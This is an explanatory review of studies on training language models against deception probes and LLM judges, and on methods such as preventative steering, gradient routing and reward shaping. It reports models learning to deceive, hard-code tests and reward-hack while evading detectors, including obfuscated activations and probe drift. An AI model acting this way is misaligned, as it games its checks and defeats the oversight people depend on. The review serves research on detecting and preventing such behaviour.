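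In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their work, Wen and colleagues write that ICM "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a task description or a constitution, because it gives limited control over how the model behaves. They suggest that people write the constitution, ICM labels which answers follow it, and people then check whether the model has interpreted it as intended. That check requires people to label at least a sample of cases, including some where the model's interpretation would differ from their own.

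## Controlled experiments on training against a deception detector

Prasad and colleagues' policy could earn a good reward by admitting a mistake, so it had little to gain from fooling the probes. In three other studies, deception or cheating earned more reward than honesty unless a detector caught it. These studies varied the detector and the training, and each found some conditions in which the model stayed honest and others in which it deceived without setting off the detector. Some researchers have also rewarded models directly for evading detectors, and some of those detectors failed, but in the three studies evasion was only one way to earn the reward.

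### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, imagine a developer with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one because they don't notice the deception, while expensive labellers notice it. The developer has the expensive labellers label a small sample of answers, trains a lie detector on those labels, and runs it on the rest. Expensive labellers then judge the answers the detector flags, and cheap labellers judge the others. The detector affects only the labels, so the policy never receives its score and no gradient passes through the detector.

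To test this scheme, the researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it, so the experiment doesn't cover subtler ways of misleading people.

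The detector is a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples, with an AUC of 0.993. The threshold determines its true positive rate (the share of lies it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of truthful answers it wrongly flags). The probe catches about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. To catch more than 99%, it has to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

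No people labelled the pairs. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, then simulated each labeller's choice with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to preferences. A simulated labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't follow from these rewards.)

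The researchers trained on the labels in two ways, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It is off-policy, meaning the model learns only from existing answers. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it writes during training. It writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

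GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The table compares the original model with three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts:

| Training | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

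The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, mostly where the lie was harmless or where, according to the background information, someone was forcing the assistant to lie. The first GRPO policy was therefore clearly more honest than the original model. Across the experiments, GRPO produced mostly deceptive policies, with deception rates above 85%, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO's deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

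The 93% policy must have learned to favour lies that the detector misses, because indiscriminate lying wouldn't have earned it a high reward. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3t on average. With t at 0.57, that is 0.29, well below the 1 it would earn by telling the truth. Such lying would earn more than honesty only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. Consistent with this, the detector used for labelling caught very few of the deceptive policies' lies.

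With a 57% detection rate, the formula labels the lie as preferred in about 38% of pairs, but the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers. At 82%, the formula labels the lie as preferred in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave think DPO does better because it trains on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie avoid detection. GRPO instead generates several answers to the same question and gets a score for each.

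GRPO's reward model must also learn to distinguish detected from undetected lies, and a good detector leaves few undetected lies to learn from. In one variant, a more powerful reward model recognised about 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of all lies, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. Between those two detection rates, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%, and the researchers doubt that the reward model's improvement fully explains the increase. At a given detection rate, the more powerful reward model generally led to more deception, so a developer who improves the reward model may also need a better lie detector.

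The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a penalty weight β below 0.05 produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught 91%, changing β made much less difference. The penalty kept the policy close to a reference model, a version of Llama that Cundy and Gleave had first fine-tuned on the preferred answers and that still lied fairly rarely. It would not keep the policy honest if the reference model were deceptive.

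Many of the lies from the 93% policy scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though it would also have caused more false alarms. This worked much less well for the DPO policy, whose truthful answers also had raised scores.

The scheme still requires a lot of expert labour. With 60,000 pairs, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers sends 48,600 answers to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave therefore tried treating every flagged answer as a lie without review. In preliminary runs, this produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught 80–90% of lies. Above 90%, deception increased again because false alarms became common and too many truthful answers were punished.

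The researchers found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all of which became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies. They expect larger models to represent deception more clearly, which would help the detector, but also to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies. DolusChat can't show how the second effect would develop in a frontier model. It also doesn't measure the quality of honest answers, so the study can't show how much the detector reduces usefulness.

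### Three outcomes in a coding task

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, ICML 2026) applies a deception probe during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model can earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to the tests. For example, if the tests check that a program for doubling numbers returns 6 for 3 and 10 for 5, a program that stores only those two answers will pass but fail on every other number. Such a program is deceptive if the model presents it as a real solution.

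The study distinguishes three outcomes of training with a penalty from the probe. With an honest policy, the model stops hard-coding. With obfuscated activations, the model still writes deceptive solutions, but its internal representation of them no longer triggers the probe. With an obfuscated policy, the model writes deceptive text of a kind that the probe scores as honest.

A frozen copy of the starting model can distinguish the last two. Suppose a person has confirmed that a program is hard-coded, and the probe gives it a score of 0.2 on the trained model's activations. If the probe gives the same text 0.9 on the frozen copy's activations, the representation has changed. If it gives 0.2 there too, it would have missed that text before training. Someone has to confirm that the program is deceptive first, because honest code would also receive two low scores.

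The researchers trained four models with different strengths of KL penalty and detector penalty. Weak penalties let models evade the detector, while sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties could produce honest policies. A strong KL penalty also helped in the earlier programming example, but a larger detector penalty helped there only when the detector's scores were graded. Graded scores may also have contributed to the results in the Atlas.

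Its finding on representation drift matters even to developers who never train against a probe, because drift occurred with or without a detector penalty. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, a probe tends to give honest solutions higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Bronson Schoen argued for leaving activations out of training so that developers could still examine them afterwards. These results weaken that argument, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also make an old probe useless.

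A new probe fitted for the coding task reached an AUC of 1.00, so the trained model's activations still separated hard-coded solutions from honest ones, even though the old probes could no longer tell them apart. But a new probe needs labelled examples of the new behaviour, which a developer may not have if the deception is unknown. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the model still represents hard-coding as deception. The probe could have learned to recognise what hard-coded programs look like, which might not help it detect a different kind of lie.

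### Probes and judges against reward hacking

The main experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, on 992 programming problems that the model initially solved about 20% of the time. A program earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. Because of a flaw in the set-up, a program could replace the function that ran the tests and pass without solving the problem. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the flaw. Each condition was run ten times, with the training data in a different random order each time. Without a detector, all ten runs learned to exploit the flaw.

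The researchers tried two realistic detectors, a deception probe and an LLM judge (Qwen3 235B). The probe was fitted to data from other tasks, including some Atlas datasets. Either detector could deduct 3 points from a program it flagged. No gradient passed through the probe, but it ran on the policy's live activations rather than a frozen copy's. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than before training. Those trained against the judge solved slightly more, but far fewer than models trained without the flaw.

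Wong and colleagues compared these detectors with artificial ones that were given the correct answer on whether a program was a hack but reversed it at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial detectors prevented hacking at least as well as the realistic ones, even when less accurate. The researchers conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than accuracy, because a policy can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern.

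Part of the difference may simply be that the deception probe missed more hacks. In tests before training, it classified 76% of programs correctly but caught only 51% of hacks, whereas an artificial detector with 70% accuracy catches 70% of them. With 49% of hacks missed, a hack would have earned an average of 0.5 + 0.49 · 3, or 1.97 points. An honest attempt would have earned about 1.26, assuming that the model solves 35% of problems, its average when hacking began to rise rapidly, and that the probe wrongly penalises 9.6% of honest attempts. Hacking would therefore have scored higher on average even for a policy that never learned anything about the probe.

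But the policies did learn to evade it. In all the runs with a probe penalty, they first wrote hacks that the probe would have misjudged from the start, which the Atlas calls an obfuscated policy. After hacking had become common, their activations also shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score, which the Atlas calls obfuscated activations. A developer who examined only the final model would see both effects but not the order in which they developed.

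Wong and colleagues measure representation drift as the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. A negative number means that the trained model looks less deceptive to the probe. They also fitted a second probe to hacks from three earlier runs without a detector. This task-specific probe had an AUC of 0.983, and they used it both in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones:

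| Detector and use | Runs | Reward hacking | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deception probe, penalty | 10 | in most runs | −0.24 |
| Task-specific probe, penalty | repeats of the 3 earlier runs | none | 0.00 |
| Task-specific probe, penalty | 7 new runs | suppressed | −0.32 |

In the new runs, the probe suppressed hacking but became less reliable, so good behaviour during training doesn't show that the probe still works. The task-specific runs also used somewhat easier problems, which probably contributed to their low rate of hacking. Few developers could afford to run training in full to fit a probe and then run it all again.

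A preliminary version of the experiment, with three runs per condition, had also favoured a task-specific probe. Using the probe as a penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With an artificial detector that was 90% accurate, hacking occurred in one of three runs. In a minority of runs across that comparison, detectors became less accurate as hacking spread, a sign of evasion. With so few runs, the difference between the probe and the artificial detector could easily be due to chance. The later result for the general probe suggests that the type of probe also matters a great deal.

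Drift can remove false alarms as well as conceal bad behaviour. In one run with a very sensitive general probe, the probe initially flagged about 60% of the policy's programs, all of them falsely, because the policy never learned to hack. By the end of training, it flagged almost none, and average drift had reached −0.2. The drift made the probe more accurate on that policy, but it could still have made the probe worse at detecting real deception later.

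The two studies disagree about what causes drift. The Atlas found that drift occurs even without a detector penalty, and its policy-gradient argument implies that an ordinary reward penalty gives a model no direct incentive to change its activations on the same text. Wong and colleagues conclude that a reward penalty is enough to cause this change. In their runs, drift was strongest at the layer the probe read, weaker at a nearby earlier layer, and absent or slightly positive at the others they measured. It increased somewhat as the penalty made up more of the reward.

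They also tested screening, which removes flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them. The probe showed no drift under screening, although some policies still learned to hack by writing text that the probe misjudged. Hacking alone therefore didn't cause the drift in this set-up. The policy-gradient derivation doesn't explain why a penalty would concentrate drift near the probe, but it doesn't rule this out, because an update that makes one text more likely also changes the activations on other texts. The studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be correct.

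One weakness of screening is that it never teaches the model that hacking is bad. Even with a detector that identified every hack, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. Some programs replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as hacks and stayed in the training data. Rewarding them taught the model to replace the function, and it later did so without solving the problem.

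Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased drift. Runs with a larger average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps tended to show less hacking (correlation −0.65). The relative size of the penalty correlated more weakly with the drift score (−0.24). When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses. Wong and colleagues count these collapses as a form of evasion because the useless responses received a lower penalty than wrong but sincere attempts.

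More capable LLM judges lost less accuracy during training than weaker ones, though all had performed similarly beforehand. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. In the first three Qwen3 235B runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. So a second detector may not be independent of the first, at least when both are language models reading the same text.

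The researchers used these lessons to redesign the detectors for two other tasks. In the first, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. The original probe penalty didn't reduce this flattery. Screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the probe had wrongly flagged 48% of acceptable answers in tests.

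In the second task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded so heavily for detail that it learned to invent facts. An improved LLM judge reduced this fabrication by 86.2 points, but the best probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had detected 68% of fabricated answers in tests but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Prasad and colleagues' probes had worked much better on a similar problem. One difference is that they fitted their probes to Gemma's own claims and repairs, whereas this probe was fitted to an existing hallucination dataset.

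### What decides the outcome

Detector accuracy matters in all three studies, but the accuracy a developer needs depends on what the policy can earn honestly. The rewards in the programming experiment make it possible to calculate this for a detector with random errors. Let e be its error rate, p the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and 3 points both the reward for passing and the penalty for a flag. The average rewards are

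hack: 0.5 + 3e

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3e

An honest attempt earns more reward than hacking when the detector's error rate, e, is less than half the model's success rate, p. Wong and colleagues give the example of a 90% accurate detector and a model that solves 35% of problems, where hacking earns an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. At the model's initial success rate of 20%, both earn 0.8. If the model solved 49% of problems, its starting rate on the researchers' easy set, an honest attempt would still earn more even with a detector that was wrong 24% of the time.

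The experiments with easier problems support this reasoning. Without a detector, all runs on the hard set learned to hack, while 60% of runs on the easy set did, and those began about 70 steps later on average. The easy problems also reduced hacking in runs with a probe or judge. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems don't seem to have just delayed hacking.

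A policy can learn to predict a real detector's errors, so the detector needs to perform better than the formula suggests. In DolusChat, indiscriminate lying no longer earns more reward than honesty once the detector catches a third of lies, but policies trained with GRPO remained mostly deceptive until it caught about 70%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on text like that seen in training. This target is reasonable for their task, but the exact figure depends on the rewards, the reward model and how easily the policy can find the detector's mistakes.

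Off-policy training makes those mistakes harder for a model to find. DPO, which is off-policy, was the safer method in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, but a model that doesn't try out its own answers also can't discover better honest solutions. The other two studies used on-policy training for programming, where exploration helps a model learn. A developer could train off-policy for honesty and on-policy for ability, but later reinforcement learning might undo some of the honesty or make the probe unreliable.

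The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit what it finds. Cundy and Gleave used a default weight of 0.1, while Wong and colleagues used 0.001 with larger rewards and didn't test other values. The two set-ups scale rewards differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the weak penalty may help explain why policies learned to hack in most of the programming runs. A strong penalty might also have slowed the learning of honest solutions. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are moving towards lower KL penalties, which would remove one of the conditions that kept their policies honest.

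Even a weight of 0.1 can't fully explain that honesty. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so at the exact optimum its probability relative to the truth increases by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward model had identified undetected lies and training had reached the optimum, even very rare ones would have become common. The GRPO policies were probably honest because the reward model failed to identify these lies, because training stopped well before the optimum, or both. Longer training or a better reward model could therefore produce a deceptive policy in the same set-up.

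In DolusChat, the model could always answer honestly by repeating the truth from the background information. But on a hard programming problem, the model may have no honest way to earn the 3 points. Wong and colleagues gave any valid but unsuccessful program a reward of 0.5, whether the model admitted the failure or made the program look like it worked. A higher reward for admitting failure would give the policy an honest alternative on problems it can't solve, as retractions did for hallucinations, but the policy might then give up on problems it could have learned to solve.

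## Experiments that use internals to steer what is learned

When a detector grades a model's answers, the model can learn to raise its score by fooling the detector. In another group of methods, a developer leaves the grades unchanged, identifies what a training example would teach, and changes the training step so that the model learns only part of it. The model then has no detector score to maximise, but it may still learn the unwanted part in another way.

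### One text, two lessons

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, calls this aim intentional design. Its main example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. A developer could avoid this by rewriting the solutions in ordinary English, but Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the text and choose during training what the model learns from it.

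The researchers first work out what the model would learn from the text. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they measure how far the gradient of the loss at a given layer points along the feature's direction, multiply this overlap by the feature's activation, and average over the tokens. A pirate feature with an activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 would score 0.6 at that token. In the example, training would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". A feature with an activation of zero always scores zero, so the method can miss a concept that training would introduce but that the model isn't yet using on that text.

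Next, a developer might try deleting the pirate part of the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · v) v

Here g is the gradient at one layer and v is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1. Goodfire reports that this method eventually fails. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tom McGrath explains that components supporting pirate speech exist throughout the network, so if the developer removes the gradient halfway through the network, training uses later components.

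In a toy model, deleting the gradient for pirate speech at one layer delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Let a be the amount of pirate speech that an early layer produces, and b the amount that a later layer produces. Both start at 0, and the total that matches the training text is 1. Each training step raises both numbers by a tenth of the remaining gap, so the total reaches 0.99 after 21 steps. If the developer deletes the pirate gradient at the early layer, only b rises, and the total reaches 0.99 after 44 steps.

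### Adding, deleting and routing

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, the method in the earlier flattery example. During training, the developer adds a multiple of an unwanted trait's persona vector to one layer's activations at every token, then stops adding it when training ends. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on rollouts that show the trait and on rollouts that don't. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) contrasts this method with inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector while the finished model generates text and leaves its weights unchanged.

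In the toy model, adding 1 unit of pirate speech closes the gap before training starts, so neither a nor b changes. The pirate speech disappears once the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer adds only 0.6, the model learns the other 0.4. If the developer adds 1.5, training pushes a + b down to −0.5, and the finished model talks less like a pirate than it did before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compares several such methods in nine set-ups, tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better.

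Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues also proposed in 2025, deletes the concept from the activations during training. In the toy model, this has the same weakness as deleting the gradient. The early layer can't contribute, so the later layer learns all of the pirate speech, which remains after the ablation ends.

But ablation can work if the model can fit the data in another way. Suppose that the correct answer to every question in a dataset is also the longest one, so a model could fit the labels by learning either correctness or length. If the developer deletes the length concept, the model can still fit every label by learning correctness. Say that each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the labels through correctness and a hundredth through a rebuilt length concept. By the end, correctness accounts for 91% of the fit and length for 9%.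 The model can still get around the ablation, but it learns correctness faster. The pirate text offers no such alternative, because knowing arithmetic doesn't help to predict the pirate words. A bypass would eventually supply all of the pirate speech, however slowly it formed.

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted lesson, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by weights that depend on the training example, where 1 lets a gradient pass and 0 blocks it. In code, they replace a layer's activations h with

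mask · h + (1 − mask) · stop_gradient(h)

The two terms add up to h, so the model's output stays the same, but only the first term passes a gradient back. Deleting the pirate gradient blocks one route for the gradient, whereas gradient routing blocks all but one.

The table shows what each method does to the toy model, with a total of 1 as full pirate speech:

| Method | Where training stores pirate speech | Pirate speech afterwards |
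|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | both layers | 1 |
| Delete the gradient at the early layer | later layer | 1 |
| Delete the concept from the early layer's activations | later layer | 1 |
| Add 1 unit of the concept during training | nowhere | 0 |
| Route the lesson to the early layer, then delete it there | early layer | 0 |

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the activations in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was also closely associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the gradient for any of those words. They call this absorption. It probably happens because once the chosen part of the network helps to predict related text, the rest has less to learn from that text.

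Absorption would let developers work with incomplete labels. In a simple reinforcement learning environment, the researchers trained a policy to visit two kinds of square, only one of which they wanted it to visit. With labels for just 1% of the data, they could still steer the policy towards the wanted squares by deleting the module responsible for the other kind. In a small language model trained on children's stories, when only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed knowledge about forests better than data filtering did.

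*Memorization Sinks* (2025) had less success with a similar method, which confined memorised text to certain neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did more damage the longer training had run. They conclude that some neurons need to learn from all of the data. Their method also kept ordinary text from updating the memorisation neurons, whereas Cloud and colleagues left the gradients from ordinary text unchanged in their work on forest stories.

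Later versions try to make the removal cleaner. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) computes all gradients normally and then discards the updates to protected parameters, because blocking a gradient partway through the network also distorts the updates to other parameters. It also switches off the removable region while training on ordinary text, so the rest of the network learns to work without that region. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar scheme to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. It moves hazardous knowledge into sub-networks that a developer can remove.

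In gradient routing, the developer uses labels to select which examples to route and chooses which parts of the model they update. The method doesn't read anything from the model's internals, but it is relevant here because it controls what an update changes. That is why a commenter on Byrnes's post suggested it for keeping beliefs and desires apart.

### Finding out what preference data teach

These methods require a developer to know what the model should not learn. Bhalla and colleagues try to identify this before training starts. They studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to analyze both answers in each pair, and grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters.

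For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average across its features. For example, if a cluster has four features that count as +1, one that counts as −1 and five that count as 0, its score is 0.3.

Such a score could be high because preferred answers are longer and activate more features overall. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic and compared each cluster's average score inside a group with its average elsewhere. If a cluster for refusals scores 0.3 on medical questions and 0.1 on everything else, the difference of 0.2 suggests that annotators favored refusals more strongly in medical answers. They sorted the pairs without using the annotators' preferences, because using them would create the differences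 they were trying to detect. They also discarded any effect that changed direction between two halves of the data.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and measured which features became more or less common in its answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between clusters. A second version of the method, which starts from a type of prompt and identifies which concepts the data reward for that type, explained 58%. Many of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to see. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't show how well the predictions would hold for other prompts.

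The method found some lessons that few developers would choose to teach. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model was less likely to refuse harmful requests after training. Other pairs taught it to agree too readily with speculative physics, to recognise benchmark questions, or to add web links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

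In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns from preference data by restricting what training could change. They froze Gemma-2-2B and trained a small adapter that could influence the model only by adding to sparse autoencoder features at one layer. The trained adapter increased the share of activity in features for style and formatting and reduced the share in features for alignment concepts such as safety or honesty. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 53% to 30%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 4%. But the adapter also fitted the preferences less well, so its smaller drop in accuracy may come partly from learning less. A full model, which has more ways to change, might also learn a different mixture of style and substance.

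### Splitting a reward into concepts

To remove a lesson, Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of concept scores. If cᵢ measures how strongly an answer expresses concept i, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, the exponential-tilt formula becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · c₁^(1/β) · c₂^(1/β) · …

Each concept multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor. If two answers differ only in flattery, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the probability of the more flattering answer relative to the other by (0.9/0.3)² = 9. Subtracting λ times the logarithm of the flattery score from the reward changes the exponent from 1/β to (1 − λ)/β. At λ = 1, the factor becomes 1, so flattery has no effect. At λ = 2, it becomes 1/9, so training discourages flattery even though the annotators preferred it.

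This subtraction is reward shaping, one of the paper's four interventions. The others are data filtering, activation steering and inoculation prompting, the name for a training prompt that asks for the trait. An appendix gives the DPO loss for steering and prompting:

loss = − log σ( βΔ + λA )

Δ measures how much training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. A measures how much the steering or the prompt already favours the preferred answer. The size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). At the start of training Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 without an intervention. If λA is 3, the factor is 0.047, and the update is only about a tenth as large. Where both answers are equally flattering, A is 0 and the update is not reduced, so the model can still learn whatever else distinguishes the two answers.

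The researchers tested all four interventions by poisoning the training data of Llama-3.1-8B with one trait at a time. The traits were excessive use of the word "goblin", cheerfulness, refusing to take a position, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning answers to show the trait. It also wrote new preference pairs, about 5% of the total, in which the preferred answer showed the trait. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a suite of benchmark tasks.

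All four interventions could reduce the traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable for the broad ones. A formal or overconfident tone runs through an entire answer, so removing the most obvious words leaves much of it in place, whereas the goblin trait depends on a single word. This seems a more likely explanation than poor detection, since the filter's directions could identify whole answers showing the trait with an AUC of at least 0.97.

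GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the poisoned answers and the examples the researchers used to compute each trait's direction, so the interventions targeted almost exactly what the data taught. This made the test easier, since unwanted traits in real data are rarely so well defined.

A second experiment used the original Dolci data, which teach models to overuse bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables. The researchers could count these by searching the text, without a language model as judge. Token filtering was now among the best methods, along with reward shaping. Both generally preserved accuracy on other tasks, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold text, for example, behaved more like a general formatting detector. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less formatting, possibly because the autoencoder had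 split bold text into several features for different contexts.

A developer who wants less formatting of every kind might welcome these side effects. They would be more serious for a developer who wants to remove flattery but keep politeness. The formula assumes that concepts are independent, and that assumption fails for flattery and politeness because a classifier for one partly measures the other.

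### "Not fighting backprop"

Goodfire groups its preferred methods under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). Under this principle, a developer changes the training problem so that the unwanted lesson no longer improves the score, or so that another lesson improves it more easily. Deleting a gradient leaves the reason for the update in place, so the same pressure returns with the next example.

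McGrath's favourite example is inoculation prompting. Suppose a programming environment rewards a model for exploiting a flawed test. If the prompt forbids this, the model learns that ignoring instructions leads to reward. If the prompt permits it, the same behaviour complies with the instructions, and the model is less likely to generalise from it. The method's main weakness, McGrath points out, is that the developer has to know in advance what to permit. A prompt about flawed tests doesn't stop the model from learning other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

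He also applies the principle to RLFR, where it was easier for the policy to fix its claims than to fool the probes, but he limits this conclusion to that case. Goodfire also says it has ways of modifying gradients that training hasn't yet got around. At the time of the interview it hadn't published them, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, so outside researchers couldn't test the claim.

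Some of the best evidence for the principle comes from a failed intervention. Because Dolci rewards compliance with some harmful requests, Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model's activations during training on the preferred answers. This worked poorly. After training, adding the refusal direction to the model had less effect than before, and the effect was still weaker, though by less, when they recomputed the direction from the trained model. They suspect that the model had learned to counteract the steering because the data still rewarded the opposite behaviour. Results improved when they steered on the rejected answers instead, to keep the model from learning that refusals are bad.

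Reward shaping did better still. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The researchers think this is because reward shaping changes the loss directly and lets training determine how the model adapts, whereas steering forces the change through a particular layer.

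But the principle doesn't reliably predict which method will work. Inoculation prompting is one of Goodfire's clearest examples of not fighting backprop, yet it gave no consistent improvement in the refusal experiments, and the researchers left it out of the results. Most earlier tests of inoculation prompting, preventative steering and CAFT used small datasets with a deliberately added flaw. A method that works on such data may not work in a full post-training run, where thousands of lessons overlap.

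The ablation example suggests that these methods should fail on tasks where the unwanted behaviour is the only way to earn the reward, as cheating may be on a hard programming problem. If one way of representing the cheat were blocked, training would still reward the model for finding another. Preventative steering could still reduce what the model learns from a fixed set of cheating answers, but in reinforcement learning the model can discover new ones.

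The methods also work less well when the data contain little evidence about the concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users, by strengthening reward shaping. Sycophancy fell roughly to its pre-DPO level and no further, while accuracy on other tasks began to drop. The model had already scored high on sycophancy before DPO, and few preference pairs outside the physics examples showed the behaviour clearly. Controlling what a model learns from new updates may do little to remove behaviour it learned in earlier training.

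Narrow combinations of concepts were difficult too. For four behaviours that occurred only with certain prompts, the best intervention reduced each one on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Another of the four, writing fan fiction with questionable content, became somewhat more common after DPO even though the researchers had filtered out the examples they could find with text patterns. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of such stories, and the researchers suggest that other preference pairs strengthened the behaviour because those pairs taught something related.

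Other behaviours depend on abilities that the developer wants to keep. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, suggested training a model not to use its theory of mind (its understanding of what people think) so that it would stop telling people what they want to hear. McGrath replied that a model needs the same ability to work out what a user is asking for. The developer would have to change only the part of the computation that uses this ability for flattery. This is much harder than subtracting a single concept, and Goodfire says its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours.

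### Choosing which lessons to keep

Someone still has to decide what the model should learn. In the work on Dolci, GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the feature clusters, and the researchers read examples and chose what to change. This takes far less labour than grading 260,000 pairs, but one wrong decision about a concept can affect thousands of them. The descriptions may also be inaccurate. For example, a cluster labelled "refusals" might include polite warnings that the developer would want to keep.

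The same tools can strengthen a trait as easily as they remove it. Reversing the sign in reward shaping made Llama-3.1-8B steadily more playful as the strength increased, but its performance on other tasks declined roughly linearly. The method has no built-in standard for distinguishing good changes from bad ones, so a developer could also use it to make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

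Goodfire proposes letting a language model with a written constitution make many of these decisions. The model would inspect what each training example was about to teach and decide what to keep. McGrath gives the example of a constitution that calls for a truth-seeking model. The supervising model could infer from it that it should reject lessons in sycophancy. This supervisor would be an LLM judge that evaluates lessons instead of answers, and it could misinterpret both the features and the constitution. It would also see only the concepts that the interpretability tools had separated and labeled. Anything else in the gradient would be learned by default, as in ordinary training.

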